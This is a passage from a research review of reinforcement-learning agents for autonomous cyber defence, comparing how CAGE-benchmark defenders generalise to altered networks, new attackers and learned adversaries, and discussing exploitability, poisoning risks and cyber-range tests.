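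Adding a host causes a different problem, because the trained neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. One more host in CAGE 2 would lengthen the observation from 52 bits to 56 and the list of actions from 145 to 156, so the neural network couldn't run without changes. In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) doubt that reserving spare inputs and outputs in advance would work, because the same position would stand for different machines in different networks.

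Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, trained agents on CAGE 2 using the design of Cardiff's winning PPO entry, then shuffled the list of hosts. Their average score over 100 steps fell from -13 to -699 against B-line and from -16 to -521 against Meander. The competition's random agent scored -727 and -566, so after the shuffle the trained agents did only slightly better than random.

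### Apple's tests on altered networks

Wolk and colleagues tested Apple's six competition entries on smaller network changes. They built three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network and ran the agents on them without retraining, for 500 episodes with each combination of attacker and episode length.

In the first network, four office computers swapped names and operating systems, which also changed the server each one led to. In the second, two enterprise servers swapped names and operating systems, but the attack route stayed the same. In the third, the machines stayed the same but red had more routes, because each of the four office computers led to two enterprise servers instead of only one of them.

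| Agent | Original network | Office computers swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 37 agents | -57.1 | -140.9 | -172.3 | -71.2 |
| Ensemble of 7 agents | -58.6 | -137.2 | -183.6 | -74.1 |
| PPO trained on a sequence of settings | -69.9 | -131.9 | -132.4 | -87.6 |
| The same with a learned code for actions | -72.3 | -166.2 | -172.5 | -103.5 |
| Tuned PPO | -73.4 | -95.2 | -165.6 | -74.3 |
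| Hierarchical PPO | -120.2 | -176.9 | -255.6 | -117.4 |

(For the two ensembles, the paper's totals after the first swap, -166.2 and -147.2, don't match the six scores listed beside them. The table adds up the six scores instead. On either count, the server swap hurt both ensembles more.)

Swapping the servers weakened the defence most. Wolk and colleagues think this was because the decoys the agents had learned to place no longer suited the servers' operating systems. Against the largest ensemble over 100 steps, B-line's damage rose from 11.5 points to 56.3 and Meander's from 19.5 to 45.1.

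Swapping the office computers mainly helped B-line, which took 54.5 points from the same ensemble, while Meander took 27.6. Meander takes over every office computer before it moves on, so it matters less which one leads where. The extra routes made no difference to Meander for the same reason, but they let B-line vary its path, and its damage rose to 19.4 points.

Wolk and colleagues conclude that the ensembles suffered most, which is true in percentages, partly because their original losses were so small. In points, the hierarchical agent's score dropped more than either ensemble's after the server swap, falling by 135. Tuned PPO coped well with the first swap, which Wolk and colleagues credit to its method of exploration, but it lost another 92 points after the second, so its advantage may have been luck.

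All six agents still scored far better than the rule that restores a host after each alert. That rule's score of about -824 changed by only a few percent on the altered networks.

Wolk and colleagues consider the swaps the least realistic of the changes, because defenders usually know the basic facts about each host. They expect unknown attack routes to be much more common. But companies do deliberately replace Windows servers with Linux ones, which would create much the same mismatch as the server swap.

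### Policies that work for any number of hosts

Graph neural networks, which KEEP also uses, avoid the fixed list by combining each host's numbers with its neighbours' in repeated rounds. All hosts share one set of weights, so the order of the hosts doesn't matter.

Consider an office computer connected to server A, which is connected to server B. The office computer has raised an alert, so its value is 1, and the servers start at 0. In each round, every host updates its value using

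new value = own value + 0.5 × average of its neighbours' values

| | Office computer | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

After two rounds, server B's value reflects an alert two connections away. The policy then scores each possible action on each host. Say the score for Restore is 4 × value - 3 and the score for placing a decoy is the value itself. On the office computer, Restore scores 1.5 and a decoy scores 1.125. On server A, Restore scores -1 and a decoy scores 0.5, and on server B, Restore scores -2.5 and a decoy scores 0.125.

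The policy turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. This gives a 42 percent chance of restoring the office computer, a 29 percent chance of placing a decoy there, and a 15 percent chance of placing one on server A. The other three actions share the rest. If a third server joins the network, the same formulas give it two scores, and the agent chooses among eight actions instead of six.

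Real graph policies work the same way but learn their formulas through training. In the agents King and colleagues built for CAGE 2, each host starts with a description that includes its operating system and whether it is the critical server. After two rounds, each host is described by 64 numbers, which the policy uses to score every kind of action on that host.

Information travels only two connections in two rounds, so a host's scores can't reflect an emergency further away. King and colleagues therefore built a second version that also keeps a summary of the whole network and adds it to each host's numbers before scoring.

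*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plain average with attention, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The agent receives only three facts about each host: its subnet, how many ports are open and whether it contains malicious files. It also receives the number of open connections between each pair of hosts.

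Entity-based policies treat the network as a set of objects, without the connections between them. Symes Thompson and colleagues used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It can relate every host to every other. One output determines the kind of action and another determines the host.

TERLA, the system in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, keeps a standard PPO policy and adapts its inputs and outputs. A graph network condenses the observation into 70 numbers, however many hosts there are. The policy then chooses one of five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a hand-written rule picks the host. The rule ranks hosts by their alerts and takes the first one that fits, so it can't prioritise the more important of two hosts with the same alerts.

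### How different were the test networks?

Papers on these agents often report success on unseen networks, but the tests vary greatly in difficulty. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), which studies attackers, finds that earlier studies differ in whether they quantify the drop in performance on new networks and whether they isolate one kind of change. Its own tests change only the machines' addresses.

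#### The same zones, or a few hosts more or fewer

TERLA's test was among the easiest because copies of a single agent defended the same zones that agent had trained in. They defended all the zones in CAGE 4 and scored -2,048, better than separately trained TERLA agents (-2,773) or ordinary PPO agents (-2,825). The result shows that one policy can learn to defend several zones of different sizes, but not that it can defend an unfamiliar network. The defence was also probably weak. KEEP scored -194, and the two scores seem to be on the same scale, since a team that did nothing scored about the same in TERLA as in other CAGE 4 studies.

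*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* trained graph-based agents in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines. Randomly removing some of three chosen hosts before each attack made no significant difference to any agent. This was a mild test, because one of the two attackers was never directed at those hosts. Against that attacker, false alerts from simulated users had a much larger effect, raising the trained agents' total penalties by 80 and 109 percent.

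King and colleagues trained agents on the standard CAGE 2 network and tested them on a range of changes to it. Shuffling every host changed the scores of their two flexible agents by less than 2 percent. They also built a version that processed the network as a graph but put the results into a fixed list before choosing an action. Its total score fell from -57 to -1,951, about the same as acting at random. Processing the network as a graph is therefore not enough if the policy still depends on the hosts being in a fixed order.

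Adding or removing one host usually made little difference to the flexible agents. The exception was removing an enterprise server, which hurt the version without a network-wide summary. That version kept defending the enterprise subnet and rarely protected the office computers. When King and colleagues added eight office computers, both versions had difficulty.

Adding even one host to a network can make a graph policy perform much worse. Ramamurthy and Dhir tested seven versions of an earlier graph agent by Nyberg and Johnson, each trained for one network size between 10 and 16 hosts. Against Meander, the versions lost 19 to 36 points on the size they were trained for and 49 to 94 on other sizes. The version trained on 10 hosts lost 29 points with 10 hosts and 57 with 11.

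Ramamurthy and Dhir's own agent lost only 15 to 19 points on these networks, but the comparison isn't fair. They had fine-tuned their agent on all seven test networks, while each earlier agent had trained on one.

#### New random networks

Yawning Titan can generate networks with entirely new connections. King and colleagues trained each agent on one random network and tested it on 50 others of the same size, running 10 episodes on each. A score of 1 means the red agent, which plays the attacker, never compromised a host.

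| Agent | 10 nodes | 20 nodes | 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of hosts | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph agent | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph agent with a network-wide summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The graph agents did far better than the fixed-list agent on 40 nodes, but on 10 nodes the simpler graph agent barely beat it. King and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on a larger network meets more varied situations and so has to learn a more general policy. The agent with the summary stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 nodes, but on larger ones its score fell faster than the simpler agent's.

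Symes Thompson and colleagues trained their entity-based agents on a new random network of the same size in every episode, and then changed the size as well. The score is the average percentage of nodes that stay clean over 100 steps. Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes, each on a different network.

| Size in training | Tested on 10 nodes | Tested on 20 nodes | Tested on 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
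| 10 nodes | 93.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 nodes | 93.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| 40 nodes | 92.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |

The paper describes the differences as negligible overall, with a slightly lower result for the agent that moved from 20 nodes to 40. That difference is larger when measured in compromised machines. On 40 nodes, a score of 97.6 means red holds about one node on average, while 95.5 means nearly two.

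This is still impressive for an agent that can't see the connections between nodes, but Yawning Titan makes the transfer easier because the agent always sees exactly which nodes red has compromised and can only restore a node or make it harder to attack. A policy close to "restore whatever red has taken" would work on almost any network. In CAGE 2, an agent must also handle missed alerts and choose decoys that suit each machine.

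#### Changes during an attack and very large networks

Ramamurthy and Dhir also changed the network halfway through an episode. A PPO agent trained on the original network lost about 0.5 points per step just before the change and 2.8 afterwards. Their graph agent had trained on the second network, but its loss still nearly doubled, from 0.7 to 1.3. They nonetheless describe this as seamless adaptation. By the end of the episode, the graph agent was losing about twice as much per step as a PPO agent trained specifically for the second network. Nyberg and Johnson's simpler graph agent handled the change better, losing about 0.9 points per step both before and after.

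In another test, Ramamurthy and Dhir's agent defended 1,000 hosts in ten subnets and lost only 2.4 points per episode to Meander. The attacker's slowness explains this low loss more than the quality of the defence does. Meander needs about three steps to scan, exploit and gain root access on a host, so in 100 steps it can't finish a subnet of 100 machines. The agent lost 50.8 points per episode to B-line, which reached Impact 23 times in 50 episodes.

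### Does training on more networks help?

Training on varied networks helps only if the policy can learn from the variety. In Symes Thompson and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO agents learned well on a single fixed network but struggled when every episode used a new one, because the meaning of each position in their input kept changing. The entity-based agents learned about equally well in both cases.

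Even flexible policies may defend less well when trained on too many different networks. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained agents on sets of 4 to 1,024 networks and tested them on those same networks. The version that scored best on the largest set lost 29 to 54 points per episode with up to 128 networks, and 118 to 178 with 256 or more. Training lasted about 20,000 episodes, or only about 20 per network in the largest set, so the decline may reflect too little training on each network rather than a limit of the design.

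The paper's test on new networks is harder to interpret. One version of the agent, trained on 32 networks, scored -18 on 50 randomly sampled networks, but the same type of agent scored -98 with 32 networks in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

KEEP's published training program replays a single network layout, although the competition generates new ones for each test episode. In late 2026, Rice and colleagues compared a KEEP agent trained this way with one trained on fresh layouts. The single-layout agent was ahead at every earlier checkpoint but finished 70.4 points behind, so a short experiment would have favoured the worse method. They used only one random seed, and repeated training of the same KEEP design produced scores as much as 127 points apart, so the final gap could be partly chance.

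A training method that works on small networks can also fail on larger ones. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* tested agents on enlarged versions of the CAGE 2 network, with 16 to 61 hosts. Changing the reward to make agents follow chosen priorities "collapses at larger network scales", but adjusting a trained policy's choices while it runs continued to work. The paper probably trained a new agent for each size, so this is evidence about training on large networks, not about moving a trained agent to a network of a different size.

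### How much worse are flexible agents on a familiar network?

An agent that treats each host as a separate case can learn that host's exact role in the attack, while a policy that shares its weights between hosts has to rely on their visible features. King and colleagues' flexible agents, which still work after the list of hosts changes, did slightly worse on the standard CAGE 2 network than Cardiff's winning agent. They scored -60.1 with the network-wide summary and -62.1 without it, compared with -54.6 for Cardiff's agent.

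Against B-line on the standard network, Ramamurthy and Dhir's agent lost much more than the Cardiff design, 41.8 points compared with 13.2. The gap was smaller against Meander, where they lost 20.5 and 16.3 points. Ramamurthy and Dhir also report that their agents needed 3 to 10 times as much training as other leading agents to reach the same performance.

Symes Thompson and colleagues found no such loss. Their entity-based agents did slightly better than ordinary PPO even on a single fixed network. But the two kinds of agent used different training programs and learning rates, and the researchers warn that other learning rates might change the gap.

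Whether a specialist agent is the better choice depends on how often the network changes. It could be for an isolated control system that stays the same for years. In an office where machines come and go every day, the network's owner would have to keep retraining the specialist or accept scores close to those of an agent acting at random.

### Rare disasters after a change

A flexible agent can do well on most new networks but occasionally lose almost all of one. Symes Thompson and colleagues trained one agent on 40 nodes and another on 10, and both had a median score of 93.5 on 10-node networks. But the 40-node agent's worst episode scored 16.1, which means the attacker held more than eight of the ten nodes on average during that episode. The 10-node agent's worst episode scored 91.0.

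Symes Thompson and colleagues report two different standard deviations for the 40-node agent in this test. In the text, they give 0.87 and describe its scores as less variable than those of the agent trained on 10 nodes. In the table, they give 7.65, five times the other agent's figure. The table's average and standard deviation would be consistent with about ten disastrous episodes in 1,000. The researchers don't investigate what the networks in such episodes had in common, which an owner would need to know before trusting the agent with a new network.

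Sandoval and colleagues found a similar pattern in CAGE 2. They trained an agent on the original network against Meander and tested it in 30-step episodes with office computers added or removed. Its median scores were close to those of agents trained separately for each altered network, but its worst scores were worse than theirs, especially on the networks that differed most from the original. They attribute the worst scores to episodes in which red stopped the operational server.

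## What happens when the attacker changes or adapts?

A defender can also meet an unfamiliar opponent on a network it knows well. Most of the agents described so far were tested against the same one or two scripted attackers they trained against, but a human intruder can change tactics after seeing how the defence responds. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, point out that an agent often cannot update its policy once it is in use. Such an agent has to be prepared for new attackers during training.

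### Swapping one scripted attacker for another

McFadden and colleagues trained blue agents in MiniCAGE against B-line, Meander, or a mixture of the two, then tested each group in all three conditions. Blue always moved first. The table shows the average scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against both |
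|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | -19.0 (-20.9 to -17.2) | -104.1 (-120.7 to -87.6) | -61.4 (-70.5 to -52.3) |
| Meander | -79.0 (-97.2 to -60.9) | -61.0 (-74.7 to -47.3) | -70.2 (-83.5 to -56.9) |
| Both | -40.2 (-47.1 to -33.4) | -79.2 (-86.5 to -71.9) | -60.2 (-65.8 to -54.7) |

The agents trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. Much of this gap is probably due to B-line's narrow route. Agents trained only against B-line get little practice defending the machines it ignores, and Meander tries to take over all of them.

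The agents trained against Meander lost 61 points even when they faced Meander, while the baseline PPO agent in the CAGE 2 competition lost about 22. The Meander-trained agents had probably not learned their own task well, so their smaller drop against an unfamiliar attacker isn't a sign of robustness.

Agents trained on both attackers lost less than agents trained on one attacker and tested against the other. They lost 79.2 points to Meander, compared with 104.1 for agents trained only on B-line, and 40.2 points to B-line, compared with 79.0 for agents trained only on Meander. But on average they did worse against each attacker than agents trained on that attacker alone. McFadden and colleagues conclude that training on both also gave the best results when either attacker could appear, though the lead over the B-line agents in that test was only 1.2 points, well within the uncertainty of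 both averages.

The best choice depends on how often each attacker turns up. Going by the averages, the B-line agents lose the fewest points if Meander carries out less than about 46 percent of the attacks, and the Meander agents lose the fewest if Meander carries out more than about 68 percent. Mixed training is best only between those two figures, and a network's owner would rarely know the percentage.

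Mixed training can work much better than this. Wolk and colleagues searched for good training settings for Apple's PPO agent, then trained it with B-line and Meander equally likely in each episode. In CAGE 2 it lost 17.0 points to B-line and 22.8 to Meander over 100 steps. CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE differ in some details, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the MiniCAGE agents did worse partly because they were poorly trained, not only because they had to prepare for two opponents.

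### Changing who moves first

An agent can fail against the same attacker it trained on if only the order of moves changes. McFadden and colleagues trained agents with the attacker moving first, with the defender moving first, or in random order, and tested them under each condition.

| Order in training | Tested with red first | Tested with blue first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
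| Red first | -15.8 | -21.0 | -18.3 |
| Blue first | -72.7 | -17.2 | -45.5 |
| Random | -28.4 | -19.9 | -24.6 |

Defending agents trained to move before the attacker lost more than four times as many points when the attacker moved first. Agents trained to move second lost only about five more points when they moved first.

McFadden and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, but it may follow from the rules of the game. Suppose red has just broken into an office computer with an ordinary user's rights and will try to gain root access in the next step. If blue moves first, it can use Remove, which evicts red in time and carries no penalty. If red moves first, it already has root access when blue acts, and Remove fails. An agent trained with red moving first therefore has to rely on Restore or on decoys it placed earlier. Both still work when blue moves first, although the agent may be penalised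 for some restores it no longer needs.

When the attacker and defender moved in random order, agents trained with the attacker always moving first scored -18.3, compared with -24.6 for agents trained with a random order. The confidence intervals are well apart. Here, training only under the harder condition produced the more robust defender. That matters for real networks, where a defender can't count on acting before the attacker's next move.

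### A less efficient attacker that did more damage

Wolk and colleagues tested Apple's CAGE 2 agents against an attacker that none of the agents had encountered. The standard Meander attacker keeps a list of the hosts it has exploited and won't exploit one again unless its latest attempt failed. This saves time, but Meander may never return to a host the defender has evicted it from. The new attacker, RandomMeander, picks any host it knows about, so it wastes some turns on hosts it already controls but also retakes hosts it has lost.

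The table gives average scores from 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | -972.4 | -794.0 |
| Acts at random | -566.4 | -428.2 |
| Restores a host after an alert | -192.6 | -175.2 |
| Ensemble of 37 agents | -19.5 | -26.8 |
| Ensemble of 7 agents | -19.8 | -26.3 |
| PPO trained on a sequence of settings | -18.2 | -24.7 |
| The same with a learned code for actions | -24.3 | -27.0 |
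| Tuned PPO | -22.8 | -37.5 |
| Hierarchical PPO | -57.9 | -42.1 |

RandomMeander is the weaker attacker by ordinary standards, since all three untrained defenders lost fewer points to it. But five of the six trained agents lost more. Tuned PPO's loss rose the most, by 64.5 percent, even though it had performed well under two of the three network changes.

The hierarchical agent improved, and Wolk and colleagues suggest that its design may be more robust because it is less closely fitted to each attacker. It had also defended so poorly against Meander that it had little specialised skill to lose, and its improvement looks much like that of the untrained defenders.

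The ensembles took only about seven points of extra damage and still did far better than the restore rule. But Wolk and colleagues had made RandomMeander just by removing one restriction from a familiar script, without designing it to beat their agents. They see the result as a hint that some untested strategy could be much more effective. They also point to two earlier studies in which learned defenders did well against fixed attackers and worse against attackers that also learned.

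### How much can an attacker gain by switching?

Exploitability puts a number on this danger. It is the amount red gains by switching from its current attack to the best attack anyone can find against blue:

exploitability = red's points with the best attack found - red's points with its current attack

McFadden and colleagues' results can serve as a small example. Suppose that every point blue loses is a point for red.

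| Blue's agent | Red uses B-line | Red uses Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against B-line | 19.0 | 104.1 |
| Trained against Meander | 79.0 | 61.0 |

If blue uses the agent trained against B-line, red gets 19.0 points with B-line and would get 104.1 by switching to Meander, so blue's exploitability is 85.1. If blue uses the agent trained against Meander, red gets 61.0 points with Meander and would get 79.0 by switching to B-line, so blue's exploitability is 18.0.

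Blue can protect itself by choosing an agent at random before each attack. If it picks the B-line agent 17.5 percent of the time and the Meander agent the rest of the time, red's average is the same whichever attack it uses:

B-line: 0.175 × 19.0 + 0.825 × 79.0 = 68.5

Meander: 0.175 × 104.1 + 0.825 × 61.0 = 68.5

Red gains nothing by switching, so exploitability within this table is 0. The random choice also limits blue's average loss to 68.5 points, while the single agent trained against both attackers lost 79.2 to Meander. The original averages are too uncertain to show that the random choice is better, but the example shows how two specialists can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

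Exploitability is only useful alongside the score, because a defence with an exploitability of 0 can still be bad. Blue still loses 68.5 points here, and a defender that lost every machine to every attacker would also have an exploitability of 0.

### Training against a growing collection of attackers

Training attacker and defender against each other's latest policy is the obvious way to prepare for an adaptive attacker, but the two sides can end up cycling through the same policies. In the table, blue's best answer to B-line is the B-line agent. Red then switches to Meander, blue answers with the Meander agent, and red goes back to B-line. Wolk and colleagues note that Hammar and Stadler had trouble getting this kind of training to settle on a good policy, even with a pool of past opponents. Hammar and Stadler obtained a defence that was more robust to changing attackers after restating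 the task as a choice of when to stop.

The double-oracle method, which Eghtesad and colleagues used to decide when to reinstall servers, avoids the circle by keeping every policy either side has learned. A payoff table like the one above records the average score of every defender against every attacker. Each side mixes its policies in proportions that form a Nash equilibrium of that table, so neither side can gain by changing its own mixture. Each new policy trains against the other side's mixture.

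Suppose red trains a new attack that takes 90 points from the B-line agent and 95 from the Meander agent. Against blue's mixture it averages 0.175 × 90 + 0.825 × 95, or 94.1 points, so blue's exploitability rises from 0 to 25.6. The new attack becomes a third column in the table, and blue works out a new mixture and trains a new agent. The process stops when neither side can find a policy that gains more than a small, chosen amount.

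Palmer and colleagues add the two sides' gains together when deciding whether to stop. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the larger gain instead, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

#### The cost of filling in the table

Training the new policies takes a lot of computation, but according to Lanier and colleagues, playing all the pairs against each other can take even more. With 20 policies on each side, there are 400 pairs. At 100 episodes per pair, that makes 40,000 simulated attacks, and doubling both collections would quadruple the number.

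Fewer episodes make the averages less accurate, which can lead to a poor mixture. A known result shows that if no figure in the table is wrong by more than some amount τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by switching to another policy in the table. This is because the calculation may overrate the chosen mixture by up to τ and underrate an alternative by up to τ. With errors of up to 5 points, for example, red might gain up to 10 points by switching.

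Lanier and colleagues proved a tighter limit, in which an error matters for blue only in proportion to how often red's mixture uses the attack in question. If red never uses an attack, errors in that attack's column can't lead blue to a bad choice against red's mixture. Their method therefore simulates the pairs most likely to affect the result and uses a trained model to predict the others. In two cyber-defence simulators, it found the least exploitable mixtures when simulation was most limited. The guarantee applies only to policies already in the table, so it doesn't cover an attack that nobody has trained.

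### What learned attackers did in the CAGE simulators

Palmer and colleagues applied the double-oracle method to CAGE 2 and CAGE 4. Red learned with PPO and could choose only from valid actions, which made its task easier. Its reward was blue's reward with the sign reversed.

In CAGE 2, blue trained with two methods in the same run, and every resulting policy went into the collection. The first method was Cardiff's winning PPO design without its rule for identifying the attacker, because that rule works only on attackers it was written for. The second was a graph-based PPO agent that King and Bowman had released.

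The released graph agent lost 117.8 points per episode to a learned attacker, which gained root access on one office computer and then repeatedly attacked the enterprise server that this computer led to. The attacker had full control of that server in about 60 percent of steps, and the agent kept restoring it. The final mixture of blue policies lost only 22.0 points to the same attacker and mostly kept it within the user subnet.

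Every policy in that final mixture was graph-based. For most of the policies trained with the Cardiff design, the collection contained another policy that did at least as well against every attacker and better against some. This is striking because the Cardiff design won the competition, but Palmer and colleagues had removed one of its main parts.

#### A late surprise

Training each new policy for the full 5 million steps took about a day. To save time, Palmer and colleagues started most runs from an existing all-round policy and trained for 1.5 million steps. From about round 11 to round 20, neither side improved significantly, and red averaged 27.3 points with its existing mixture. An observer could easily have concluded that blue's defence was nearly unbeatable.

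Palmer and colleagues then trained an attacker from scratch for the full 5 million steps. It took 93.1 points from the same blue mixture, more than three times as many as the earlier attacker. The gap of about 65.8 points is a lower limit on how exploitable blue had been all along. The new attacker both started fresh and trained for longer, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

Blue recovered without learning anything new. Once the new attacker was in the payoff table, a different mixture of the existing blue policies cut red's average to 29.8 points. Some policies that had looked unnecessary turned out to be useful, which is a strong argument for keeping old ones. In practice, though, blue would have had to suffer the new attack, or at least know about it, before changing the mixture.

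Blue also benefited from potential-based shaping, with hints drawn from earlier policies' predictions of future reward. Over ten short runs per setting, graph agents trained with these hints lost an average of 29.8 points to red's mixture, compared with 38.3 when trained without them. The hints made no significant difference to red.

#### CAGE 4

KEEP scored -193.7 against the standard attacker in the CAGE 4 competition. It scored -448.2 against an attacker that Palmer and colleagues had trained for 5 million steps to beat it, and -492.3 against another learned attacker.

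New blue teams cut the loss against the first of those attackers to between 369 and 378 points. They blocked traffic into the most valuable zones much more often than KEEP did. The results don't show how much of the remaining loss came from blocking that interrupted users. After one round, blue's mixture no longer included KEEP.

The average result then changed little, from -408.7 after the first round to -411.9 at the end, even when Palmer and colleagues gave red full training runs from scratch. They conclude that their defenders are robust against learning attackers, which struggle to find new tactics that work. This conclusion should be treated with caution, because the search had also seemed to be over in CAGE 2.

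### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a defence may still have weaknesses when a search finds no such attack. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster from the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, shows how easily this limit is overlooked. It reports that a double-oracle framework from BAE Systems reduced blue's exploitability in CAGE 2 from 39.52 to -12.50. It describes this as a 132 percent reduction and adds that red was "unable to win".

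True exploitability can't be negative, because red can always keep its current attack, so its best possible attack must do at least as well. A figure of -12.50 means that the newly trained attacker scored 12.5 points worse than the attackers red already had. It measures a failure of red's training, and a worse training method would have produced a number that looked even better. The same framework reduced exploitability from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE, another cyber gym, where a genetic algorithm searched for attacks. That figure stayed above zero, so red was still finding slightly better attacks at the end.

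Palmer and colleagues' later tests show how much the estimate of blue's exploitability depends on the search for new attackers. Late in the CAGE 2 run, red's mixture was averaging about 29.7 points. New attackers that started from the all-round policy averaged between 24.2 and 24.9, which would put blue's exploitability at about -5. Against the same blue mixture, two attackers trained from scratch for longer scored 28.6 and 29.5, which would put it at about -1 or just below 0.

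Palmer and colleagues call the end point of their method a resource-bounded equilibrium, meaning that neither side can find an improvement with the computing power and training methods available. A better-equipped attacker may still find one. They write that even the best framework will struggle to produce robust defenders if it trains them "against weak Red solutions".

Some evidence from CAGE 4 suggests that the learned attackers were weak. The destructive attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote by hand took 1,116 points from KEEP, more than twice as many as the strongest learned attacker took in Palmer and colleagues' experiment. The two set-ups may differ in ways that favoured the hand-written attacker. But if training missed an attack that damaging, the learned attackers' results would be weak evidence of what a skilled opponent could do.

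A more convincing test would train many attackers, using different starting points and methods, and report the best one. Researchers could also try the same search on a defender with a known weakness, such as the graph agent that lost 117.8 points. If the search can't find that weakness, its failure to find one in a new defender is little evidence that the new defender is robust.

The simulator also limits the attacks red can discover to those built from actions it offers. In these experiments, red's only objective was to lower blue's reward. Provoking a needless Restore earned it a point, but an attacker trying to steal customer records might not care about that. Lanier and colleagues let the two sides value outcomes differently, which is more realistic but makes the result harder to use as a guarantee. If blue's loss is always red's gain, an equilibrium mixture limits blue's loss whatever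 red does. When the two sides' aims differ, an attacker with unexpected goals can hurt blue more than the calculation predicts.

### Misleading the defender

An attacker can also target the agent's view of the network. The simplest method needs no tampering, because red's own actions produce much of what blue sees. Foley and colleagues' defender chooses its specialist from the attacker's opening moves, so an attacker that starts like Meander and later behaves like B-line, as RedSwitch does, could leave the wrong specialist running. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, the Meander specialist lost 79 points to B-line, compared with 19 for the B-line specialist. Choosing from a mixture at random avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on red's actions.

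Attackers could also mislead an agent with false alerts. In the cyber-range experiment, false alerts from simulated users did a lot of harm even though they weren't designed to deceive the agents. An intruder who could trigger alerts on chosen machines might do more, by provoking restores that interrupt staff or by drawing attention away from the real target.

A small change to a neural network's input, chosen for its effect on that network, can produce a completely different output, and ordinary noise may not reveal this weakness. Wolk and colleagues warn that defensive agents may be susceptible to such inputs, which are called adversarial examples. In CAGE 2, a single altered bit could make a compromised server look clean. An attacker would have to take over the detection system to alter that bit, or choose actions that produce the desired alerts.

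Poisoning happens while the agent is still learning. If an attacker can falsify some of the observations or rewards, the agent may learn that a harmful response is a good one and repeat that mistake even when its observations are accurate. Researchers have demonstrated this with agents that defend simulated software-defined networks, including cases where the attacker had no direct access to the agent and could see only part of the network. The danger is greatest for an agent that keeps learning on a live network, because an intruder there can influence what it learns from. An agent trained entirely in a private simulator is harder to poison.

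Most protections tested so far try to make training harder or to undo the manipulation. Adversarial training exposes the agent to falsified observations so that it learns to act sensibly despite them. Another method shifts each observation in the opposite direction to the change an attacker is expected to make. In simulation, this reduced the effect of poisoning, with little harm to training when there was no attack. Both methods depend on guessing what kind of tampering to expect.

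McFadden and colleagues recommend testing agents with noisy observations and against attackers that adapt. Miles suggests that trained attacking agents could also discover attacks on the defending agent itself. They can do this only if the simulator lets them tamper with the defender's alerts or training. The standard attackers in CAGE 2 have no such actions, so a defender can do well against all of them without being tested for resistance to tampering.

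## Has a trained agent defended a real network?

Trained agents have defended virtual machines running real software, and researchers have tried a few on physical equipment. None of the best-documented tests took place on a network people depended on for work.

The tests fall into four levels of realism: simulation, emulation, test beds with physical equipment, and use on an organisation's working network. The CAGE competitions and most other experiments were run in simulation.

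### CybORG's emulator

According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, CybORG's developers used its emulator to check that actions, observations and state changes were consistent with the simulator. This tested the simulator's rules but did not test a trained defender. The check either didn't cover CAGE 2 or missed the faults that Emerson and colleagues later repaired.

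*Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, says the emulator can be used to validate trained agents but notes that it is closed source. Outside researchers therefore can't easily use it. Hicks and colleagues report that Cyberwheel's developers tried to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG, then built their own system for six reasons, including the lack of an emulator.

### A two-hour attack on 37 virtual machines

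A much fuller test took place in Crate, a platform that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for national and military cyber exercises. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports 134 runs on a network that handles maintenance records, spare parts and pay. The team trained its graph-based agents for 2 million steps in a simulator and then connected them to Crate's virtual machines. The earlier tests on emulated networks that the paper reviews all had fewer than ten hosts.

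The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses and carries out real attack techniques. In its "guided" setting, Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more techniques available. Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines.

The agent received new alerts every 30 seconds from Wazuh, a security monitoring system. It could shut down a machine, block a machine's traffic to other subnets, or wait. It had no command to undo a shutdown or a block, so a mistake lasted until the end of the two hours.

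The score is the sum of the penalties for the attack and the defence. Each machine has an availability rating from 1 to 5, and shutting it down adds that many points at every later step. Blocking its traffic adds half as many. An office computer has a rating of 5, so shutting one down at the start adds 5 points at each of 240 steps, or 1,200 in total. The table shows the average penalties with simulated staff present, and lower numbers are better.

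| Defender | Guided: attack + defence | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack + defence | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 |
| Rule that acts on every alert | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 |
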